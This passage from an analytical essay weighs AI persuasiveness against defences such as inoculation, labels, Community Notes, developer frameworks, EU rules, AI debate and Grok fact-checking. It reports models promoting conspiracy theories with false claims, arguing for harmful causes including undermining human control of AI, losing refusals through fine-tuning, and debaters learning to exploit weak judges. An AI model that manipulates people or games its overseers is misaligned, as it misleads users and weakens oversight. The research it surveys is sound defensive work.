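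In the studies Hölbling and colleagues list, all five estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from single messages, and all three for Claude come from conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats. Since conversation alone added about 3 points in the British experiments, the switch to conversations could have produced the whole trend even if the models had not improved. When Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model and format statistically, GPT-3 appeared more persuasive than GPT-4. They advise caution about this result because 12 estimates are too few for such an analysis.

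### Persuasion and general ability

Other AI abilities have grown much faster than persuasion. Chen and colleagues cite the organisation METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete on its own doubled about every seven months in the six years to 2025. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in a year and a half. From June 2024 to December 2025, the best score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 54% to 93%. Over a similar period, the average effect of a persuasive conversation rose by about half, from 8.6 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to about 12.8 for the AI that beat the canvassers, and part of that increase may come from different issues and better instructions.

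The comparison somewhat overstates the other abilities' progress relative to persuasion. Task length has no upper limit, but someone whose agreement is already 80 out of 100 can move only 20 points higher. A better model is also more likely to find the one correct answer to a science question, whereas a listener may have good reasons to disagree with even the best case for a policy.

General ability is also a poor guide to which model will persuade best. According to xAI, Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, about twice what OpenAI's o3 had scored a few months earlier. Yet Grok 4 was generally the least persuasive model in both of Chen and colleagues' studies. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the larger GPT-4.5. So a sharp rise in general test scores is weak evidence that persuasive power has risen sharply too.

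### How Kokotajlo's 2021 guesses turned out

In his 2021 comments on Barnes's report, Kokotajlo put figures on his more mundane scenario, which he did not offer as a firm prediction. In it, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper by 2026, and content made with the latest AI tools in 2025 has twice the effect of similar content in 2020. As an illustration, he supposed that in 2020 each weekly hour of one-sided media moved people 2 percentile points along the ideological spectrum.

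A doubling looks wrong when comparing content of the same kind. Most of the comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues collected were between single messages by AI and by humans, and AI had no clear overall advantage. Meta's AdLlama raised clicks by 6.7% over an older AI model. Even the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' August study, which are a different kind of product from an ad, were only 37% to 50% more persuasive than the immigration ad. However, Kokotajlo was describing the effect of years of AI-made media, which no one has measured.

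In conversation, AI moved people 12.8 points, nearly double the 6.9 points for professional canvassers. Kokotajlo was roughly right about how much persuasion would improve, but wrong about where, since his scenario specified "no exciting chatbots" and the improvement came in conversation.

In his story *What 2026 looks like*, also from 2021, Kokotajlo imagined propaganda improving surprisingly fast because its makers used the audience's reactions as a training signal. Meta's advertising and the reward model in the British experiments both use this method. His prediction about speed is harder to check because he gave no number. He also imagined the internet dividing into a few large ideological camps, each with its own censorship and propaganda, which experiments on single conversations can't test.

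### What a proper time series would need

To find out whether language models are becoming more persuasive steadily or in jumps, researchers would have to test each new model on the same issues, with the same instructions and on the same kind of people. No study has done this over several years. GPT-5's results show that researchers should also test each model with the instructions that suit it best. Otherwise, a new model might seem less persuasive only because the old instructions don't suit it.

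Such a series would be expensive but feasible. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the usual rule of thumb gives the number of people needed to detect one year's growth of 1.1 points between two models:

16 × 20² / 1.1² ≈ 5,300 for each model

Testing ten models would take about 53,000 people, somewhat more than the 42,357 who took part in the British experiments. About 520 people per model would be enough to detect a sudden gain of 3.5 points.

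Each round should also include some models from the round before, as Chen and colleagues did with Grok 4. If the same model, given the same instructions, became less persuasive from one year to the next, the cause would have to be a change in the audience or the issues. People might have learned to distrust chatbots, or might already have heard the arguments. Repeating the tests would therefore measure defences as well as persuasion tools.

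## How well do people, labels and rules resist persuasion?

People bring their ordinary scepticism to persuasion experiments, so the measured effect already accounts for it. Teachers, social media platforms, AI developers and governments have added other defences. We can judge these by how much they reduce that effect, and by how well they still work when persuaders change tactics.

### Warnings and inoculation

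The simplest defence is to warn people that someone will try to persuade them, which gives them a chance to think of objections. It may not be enough. Participants in the 2024 election experiments knew that the chatbots would argue for Harris or Trump, and their support still moved by 2 or 3 points. (They might have moved further without the warning.)

Inoculation adds practice to the warning. In 1961, the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis attacked beliefs that almost everyone holds, such as that people should brush their teeth regularly. On a 15-point scale, agreement averaged about 12.6 without an attack and 6.6 after one. It was 10.3 among people who had first studied some arguments against the belief along with rebuttals. The share of the attack's effect that this practice removed was:

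(10.3 − 6.6) / (12.6 − 6.6) ≈ 62%

This was close to a best case because hardly anyone had heard an argument against brushing their teeth, whereas voters already know most of the arguments about a famous politician.

Modern inoculation usually teaches people to recognise a manipulation technique instead of a particular argument. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues published tests of short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dilemmas. They ran some of the videos as YouTube advertisements, for about five cents per view, and quizzed viewers within a day. Viewers identified the technique in an example about 5 percentage points more often than people who had not seen the video. The quiz did not test whether viewers had become harder to persuade.

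The benefit also fades. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that the effect of an inoculation game lasted at least three months when they kept testing players, but had largely gone after two months when they did not. The games may also improve discernment less than they seem to. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed several studies of such games and found that players had mostly become more suspicious of true and false headlines alike.

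Once people have learned to spot a trick, a persuader can switch to another, and anyone who wants to inoculate the public against the new one has to identify it, make another video and pay to show it. AI also may not need tricks. The models that beat champion debaters did so by making dozens of factual claims, and a lesson on scapegoating doesn't help people judge those claims.

### Media literacy

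Media literacy lessons teach general habits, such as checking who published a story and whether anyone else has reported it. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) tested tips that Facebook had shown its users. Among Americans who read the tips, the share who considered a typical false headline accurate fell from 32% to 24%. A smaller effect remained several weeks later. The tips also helped well-educated Indians who took the survey online, but not people in a mostly rural part of India.

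Longer teaching does not always work better. Sumitra Badrinathan gave adults in the Indian state of Bihar an hour of in-person training and found no overall improvement in their ability to identify false stories. A later project in Bihar, which she ran with other researchers, gave teenagers a classroom course over about 14 weeks, and they were still better at telling true from false four months after the course ended.

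General habits last longer than warnings about particular tricks, but some go out of date. One of Facebook's tips was to look out for misspellings and awkward layouts, but language models have made these much less useful clues. The advice to look for other reports still works as long as the persuader hasn't also produced them. Even good advice takes years to reach most of a population through schools, and most voters have already left school.

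### Labels that disclose AI authorship

Telling people that AI wrote a message did not make it less persuasive in an experiment on 1,601 Americans, reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing it to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

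The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but support rose about as much in this group as among those who saw no label. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so the label might have removed up to about a sixth of the effect, but probably not more. The label also did not clearly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

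The study, which later appeared in *PNAS Nexus*, tested the label "expert AI model" on unfamiliar issues, and that label may inspire more confidence than "AI-generated". *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes another experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought AI had written them, especially compared with arguments they attributed to a human expert. Gallegos and colleagues' result is the better guide to what a label would do, because they directly measured how messages affected people rather than what people thought of the messages.

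They suggest that labels made little difference because the messages relied on evidence and logic, which people find credible whoever the author is. A label might do more to weaken a made-up personal story. If so, a persuader who has to label messages can stick to facts, which is how AI persuades best anyway.

### Detecting AI text and fake accounts

Labels also depend on persuaders honestly disclosing their use of AI or on others reliably detecting it. In experiments that Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023, participants did little better than chance at telling whether a person or AI had written a profile. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan note in *Can AI persuade us?* that people who are more familiar with AI are not consistently better at recognising its writing.

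Having a good reason to be careful doesn't seem to protect people either. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of the UK's AI Security Institute describes games with 16,000 people. Players had an incentive to keep a secret from their partner if the partner was an AI, but AI systems were better than humans at getting the secret out of them.

Software has improved more than people have at detecting AI-written text. When OpenAI released a detector in January 2023, it caught only 26% of AI-written text in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If AI had written 100 of 1,000 posts, the detector would have flagged 26 of those and 81 of the 900 by humans, so about three quarters of the flagged posts would have been written by humans. OpenAI withdrew it after six months. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found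 that the best commercial detector made very few mistakes on passages of medium length or longer.

Detectors of AI-written text have less to work with when messages are short, and persuaders can edit the text or test new drafts against the detector until one passes. Detection alone also has little value if people respond to AI-written arguments as they do to any others. It is more useful to platforms trying to remove networks of fake accounts, which can make an unpopular view look common. Platforms can also look for accounts that post at the same times or share an internet connection. But a careful operator can still escape notice. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI to post more than 1,000 comments on a Reddit debating forum over several months, and the forum's users learned of it only when the researchers told the moderators.

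### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A platform could require evidence that each account belongs to a real person, instead of looking for fake ones. Many already ask for a phone number, but this check costs little to get around. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found in 2025 that passing it cost about 26 cents with an American number, or $260 for 1,000 accounts, and almost $5 with a Japanese one.

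In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a stronger check called a personhood credential. An issuer, such as a government, confirms that someone is a real person and gives him one credential, which he can use to prove to a website that he is a person without revealing who he is. The website receives a code for him that never changes, so he can't open a second account there. Other sites receive different codes, so two sites can't combine their records of him.

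Someone who wanted 1,000 accounts would then need 1,000 people to cooperate. They might agree to rent out their credentials, but this would cost more and be riskier to hide. The defence doesn't need updating whenever persuaders find a new argument, because it ignores what accounts say. For the same reason, it wouldn't stop a real person from pasting in text from a chatbot, or a company's own chatbot from persuading its users. Building the system would take years, and people without the right documents might lose access to public debate. No experiment seems to have measured how much such a credential would reduce persuasion.

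### How Community Notes chooses corrections

Fact-checking deals with the claim instead of its author. On X, users can propose notes to correct misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

The software infers who usually disagrees from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. In simplified form, it fits this model to all the ratings:

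rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for support that comes from one side, so that it doesn't count as helpfulness. Suppose there are two camps of raters, with viewpoints of −1 and +1, and leave out the first two terms. Everyone in the first camp rates Note A helpful (1), and everyone in the second rates it unhelpful (0). The model fits these ratings with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of −0.5:

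first camp: 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1

second camp: 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0

Note B appeals to 80% of the first camp and 70% of the second, which gives it a helpfulness of 0.75 and a viewpoint of −0.05. If the first camp supplied nine tenths of the raters, Note A would win a simple vote by 90% to 79%. The model would still rank Note B higher, because adding raters from one camp doesn't change the other camp's opinion.

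This makes the system hard for one side to capture. A persuader could still try to game it by having fake accounts build up rating histories typical of each camp, then all vote the same way on the notes that matter to him.

### What the notes prevent

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. Only 6,757, about 17%, received one. For each of these, the researchers combined posts without notes into a composite that had spread in the same way until the note appeared, then compared how the two spread over the next 48 hours.

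After a note appeared, a post gained 46% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%, because so much of the spread had already happened. The effect on reposts depended heavily on the delay:

| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
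| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Each row covers a quarter of the notes, so half of them took more than about 23 hours. The posts in different rows may differ in other ways, but arithmetic shows why delay matters. Suppose a false post would receive a million views, and a note reduces the views still to come by 13.5%. The note prevents 121,500 views if it appears after the first 100,000, but only 13,500 if it appears after 900,000.

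Delay may also explain some conflicting results. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes two analyses by the same researchers, one finding that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% and the other finding that notes had no effect on engagement. An earlier paper, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), compared engagement before and after X expanded the programme, rather than before and after each post received a note. It suggests that notes may have had too little effect because they appeared after the early stage, when posts spread fastest. So a note can substantially reduce the spread of the post it corrects even if the programme does little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

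X has since made its software faster and now automatically attaches an existing note to other posts with the same image or link. This helps against a persuader who keeps reposting the same picture, but not one who uses AI to make a new picture each time. Slaughter and colleagues also warn that people who stop sharing a claim may still believe it.

Public notes have a more basic limitation as a defence against chatbots. They work because thousands of people can see the same post, but when a chatbot misleads someone, nobody else is in the conversation to propose a correction.

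### What OpenAI stopped tracking

The company that makes a chatbot can control what the chatbot says in private conversations. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. According to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy to be tracked. OpenAI did not say there which of these tests persuasion failed, but a gradual decline in public reasoning would meet the last one only if it were impossible to remedy.

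OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. It restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates misuse such as covert influence operations, and publishes rules for its models' behaviour. In the October 2025 version of these rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

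In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on its list of risks for further research. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought it reasonable to rely on the terms of service because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Gausen gives this view some support and argues that a model's influence depends on who is using it, for how long and in what setting, so testing the model alone is not enough.

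OpenAI has since revised or begun revising both policies. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, mainly for stated reasons of cybersecurity and control of its own models. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. In late October, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, by the company's account, its current models do not yet fully follow the new version.

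A company can change its rules within days, but it can enforce them only on its own customers. A campaign that loses access to ChatGPT can switch to an openly available model, and even small open models can become much more persuasive with the right help.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities in its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model crosses the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this would be likely to cause severe harm.

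*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google tests for manipulation. Its nine studies, on public policy, finance and health, involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants discussed a topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and, in one version, instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others read one-sided information cards. The researchers measured changes in participants' beliefs and whether they would commit money.

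The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but its effects varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. This is a problem for defences that scan conversations for signs of manipulation, because the conversations with the most signs may not be the most harmful.

The threshold also depends on tests that can detect a change. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, examines Google's published results for Gemini 3 Pro. Google reported that the model tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models did, but saw no evidence that it was more successful. Yet on one measure, the average odds of changing someone's mind had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the test had too few participants to tell whether this was chance.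 A developer who runs a small test and treats "no significant increase" as "no increase" can miss a real danger.

### Will models agree to persuade people of harmful things?

Testing whether a model refuses to persuade is much cheaper than measuring its effect on people. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for 600 statements, from harmless opinions about cake to encouragement of terrorism and murder. Another model played the person they were trying to persuade, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt at persuasion. Three human raters agreed with its judgements 84% of the time.

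Nearly all the models would argue for conspiracy theories. Many also tried to persuade people to do things that the models refused to help with directly. On 100 clearly harmful topics, GPT-4o refused every request for practical help but attempted persuasion 59 times. The developers had apparently trained their models not to help with crimes, but had paid less attention to stopping them from promoting crimes.

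*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) reports that after the researchers told Google about their results, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less likely to attempt persuasion on extreme topics. When the researchers tested newer models in February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever complied with requests to argue for clearly harmful statements, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. It complied with about 25% when set to reason for longer, compared with about 90% when it reasoned less.

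So developers can fix this problem within months and undo the fix just as quickly with their next model. *CogManip* (2026), a set of tests scored by an AI judge, suggests that more capable models do not automatically have this problem. Four of the five models with the highest general scores were also the most manipulative, but the other, GPT-5.4, was not.

Refusals are also easier to remove than to add. When Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's customisation service, its refusal rates on the harmful topics fell from 9–39% to almost zero. Models mainly refuse extreme requests, and even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. A model that refused to argue for anything controversial would be of little use for ordinary politics, so refusals don't prevent most political persuasion.

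### European rules on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban applies only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion app that talked a user into emptying his savings account might meet that test. A chatbot that moved a million voters by 3 points each would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether shifting an election was significant harm and who had suffered it.

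A voluntary code of practice under the Act goes further for developers of the most capable models. It lists harmful manipulation, including the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations, among the risks that signatories must assess and reduce. This would bring persuasion back into the safety work of a company that had dropped it, provided the company signed and regulators checked its work.

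Article 50, which the EU scheduled to apply from August 2026, requires people who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI wrote it. The text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign can avoid the label by having an employee approve each message, though this would be impractical for thousands of live conversations. The exemption may not matter much, given how little labels changed persuasion in the American experiment.

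### Which defences can respond fastest?

The table ranks the defences by how quickly they can respond to something new, such as a false claim or persuasive tactic. Where no one has measured the response time, it gives a rough estimate.

| Defence | Likely response time | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | About a day (2023) | One public post |
| Developers' changes to their models | Days to reverse an update; months to retrain | Behaviour of the company's own models |
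| Detection and removal of accounts | Weeks or months | Networks of fake accounts |
| Inoculation | Weeks or months, then regular reminders | A known argument or trick |
| Media literacy | Months for a course; years for a population | Unreliable sources in general |
| Legal rules, including compulsory labels | About four years | Whatever the law defines |
| Personhood credentials | Years to introduce | Multiple accounts, whatever they post |

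The estimate for legal rules comes from the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its ban on manipulation took effect nearly four years later. In that time, ChatGPT launched and reached hundreds of millions of users.

A persuader can have AI rewrite a message in seconds and test the new version within days. None of these defences can keep up if it has to identify each new message or trick first. Speed matters less for defences that work as well against new arguments as old ones, such as limiting each person to one account or making a habit of looking for a second source. A slow takeoff might give a society time to build such defences, but only if the society starts before it knows which tactics it will face.

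## Can AI strengthen defences as fast as it strengthens persuasion?

Kokotajlo predicted in 2020 that defences would improve along with persuasion tools, but said little about how. In the comments on his post, Wei Dai asked which defences Kokotajlo had in mind. Dai could think of only two that would work in the long run. People could solve metaphilosophy, so that their AI systems could recognise and filter out arguments that are persuasive but incorrect. Or they could retreat into a circle of trusted people and AI systems and block all outside communication.

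Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run, but thought there would be other hurdles to overcome first. For the short run he mentioned AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, though he was not confident that it would work. He also credited the internet with Wikipedia and with keeping conversations where anyone can find them. He was optimistic that technology could help in ways people had not yet thought of.

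People who retreat into a circle that lets in no outside arguments can't learn from outsiders that they are wrong. Some people may live like this already. Kokotajlo's post quotes a LessWrong user, Benquo, who wondered whether most people treat taking arguments at face value as a security risk, and look instead at whether the speaker seems friendly.

Nobody has built Dai's filter. But people would need it much less if correct arguments usually persuaded better than incorrect ones, because more persuasive AI on both sides would then favour the truth. Researchers have tested this on conspiracy theories.

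### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an encouraging result in *Science* in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that low two months later, a far more durable effect than those in the political experiments. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

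Some participants resisted the chatbot. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) analyses the transcripts and reports that resistance was central for the people most invested in a theory. Several dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one complained that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth".

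The 2024 study tested only whether AI could argue people out of a conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion both for and against conspiracy theories, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants each named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated check classified 91% of the theories as false. The experiments had no control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in belief among people who discussed something else.

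The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after promotion than after debunking. But debunking produced large changes of mind more often, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion.

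The table gives the average change for each model, and the share of the model's checked claims that were false when it was promoting a theory:

| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
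| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

These figures suggest that promotion and debunking improved about equally. With standard GPT-4o, promotion raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9. Averaged over the three newer models, the figures were 20.1 and 20.3, so both effects grew by 7 or 8 points. The comparison is loose, because the newer models' results come from a separate experiment with a somewhat different procedure. But similar gains are what we would expect if a model uses the same skills to mislead people as to inform them.

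### What an accuracy rule can do

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the rise in belief by almost two thirds, while debunking worked about as well as before. The model did not promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it as it presented the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

When the model did comply, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's, or between 7 and 8 points. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and omitting context. Someone who checks such a conversation claim by claim will find little to correct.

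GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had an accuracy rule of its own. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied 88% to 97% of the time. All four were among the most capable models available, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them.

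The developer has to set the rule, because propagandists are unlikely to add it to their own instructions. Even then, they can switch to a model that has no such rule.

### Corrections and public posts

Participants who had heard the case for a theory were then told, in a second conversation, that the AI had misled them, and were shown why its false claims were wrong. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. In the experiment with newer models, corrections reversed the effect of promoting a theory but left the effect of debunking intact. The truth may therefore have an advantage across several conversations that it doesn't have in a single one.

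But a propagandist doesn't send his targets a correction, so someone else has to reach them. If a share *c* of the people he misled receive one, the average change in belief is:

13.6 − 19.2*c*

This is zero when *c* is about 71%, so corrections would have to reach about seven in ten of the people misled to bring average belief back to its starting point, even if they worked as well as in the experiment. They would probably work less well, because the participants heard the correction immediately, as part of the study that had deceived them.

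The truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, private belief rose by more than 20 points, but the share who would post in favour rose by less than 9, which could be chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. This caution would slow the spread of a false belief from person to person, though perhaps not in a group where the belief is already popular. The participants only imagined sharing their posts, because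 asking them to spread conspiracy theories would have been unethical.

### Two models argue and a judge decides

AI debate is an attempt to use one model's persuasive skill to check another's. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question, and a person or weaker model decides who is right. In training, the winner gets the reward. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

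Suppose two models debate the earlier question about the chance that someone who tests positive for a rare disease has it. One answers 95% and the other about 2%. The second points out that about 50 healthy people test positive for every sick one. The first must dispute that number or explain why it doesn't matter. The judge couldn't have worked out the answer alone, but he can check the multiplication behind that number. If this works in general, a developer could reward accurate explanations without paying an expert to check each one.

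Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the method on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. A judge chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In each of three rounds, each copy wrote up to 100 words, having seen only the previous rounds. The judge then chose again.

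Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong about two times in five. They began below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken view of the general subject. Other people instead talked with a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, whether or not it was true, and their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The percentages imply that the debate group had about 90 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

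Earlier results were also mixed. Carro and colleagues review experiments in which short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, debate raised human accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

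Whether more persuasive AI helps or harms may depend on how many advisers people hear from. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which judges agreed with a single adviser more often as the adviser became stronger. Their accuracy fell because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. But in debates where the judge could not see the text, training the debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate. Greater persuasiveness can therefore help the defence when people hear both sides and the offence when they hear only one, as they usually do when they ask a chatbot about politics.

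### AI judges can be persuaded too

People won't have time to judge millions of debates, so a large system would need AI judges, whose results are less consistent. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

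Combining human judges' answers by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges' answers produced a significant gain. When similar models discussed a case together, those in the minority switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than from a wrong answer to a right one. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern. A company that ran a thousand copies of one model as fact-checkers might therefore get little more protection than it would from a single copy.

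Training on debates also gives models practice at fooling the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which this training made answers to mathematical questions more accurate but also taught the debaters to exploit the weaker model judging them. Another experiment, however, found that debate training made models less likely to game their reward than a standard method did.

These methods have to keep working as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but every method became less successful as the stronger system improved. If judges improve more slowly than debaters, even a good method of debate will protect people less over time.

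### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Many people already use an AI fact-checker in public. Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, in a reply and ask whether a post is true. It usually answers in seconds, whereas half the human-written notes in the 2023 data took almost a day or longer.

However, *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on the site and found that its replies typically reached small audiences. A displayed note, by contrast, appears under the post for everyone who sees it. Only 17.8% of the exchanges were requests to verify something, and more than three quarters of users tagged Grok just once.

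*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared ratings by Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI service, with those of professional fact-checkers. On 100 posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A newer analysis of 188 posts, reported in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), puts Grok at 57.9% and the fact-checkers at 59.3%. So Grok may agree with professionals nearly as often as they agree with each other. This is a low standard for the hard cases that people argue about, and agreement with one fact-checker does not prove that a rating is right.

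Tests with other claims have had worse results. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere asked 15 models to predict how the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 political claims. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the models did poorly by themselves but better when given selected evidence. Claims about wars are particularly difficult to check because little reliable evidence is available at first. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's inconsistent answers during the June 2025 conflict. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok sometimes missed manipulated images in the 2026 war and sometimes relied on professional fact-checkers.

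An AI fact-checker's mistakes can make people worse at judging the news. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people headlines along with ChatGPT's assessments. ChatGPT recognised most of the false headlines, but its assessments did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People became less likely to believe true headlines it had called false, and more likely to believe false ones it was unsure about.

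### Confirming what is true

AI checkers also confirm true posts, which Community Notes do not. Wack and Warren examined 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the posts Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. In a smaller sample, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, so the even split is probably not just an artifact of Grok.

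If these verdicts are roughly right, people who ask for a check on X doubt true posts about as often as false ones. Some of the requests were jokes or taunts, but excluding them made little difference. X does not display notes that confirm a post, but contributors had written 2,981 of them on these posts. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about had a displayed note.

### When AI writes the notes

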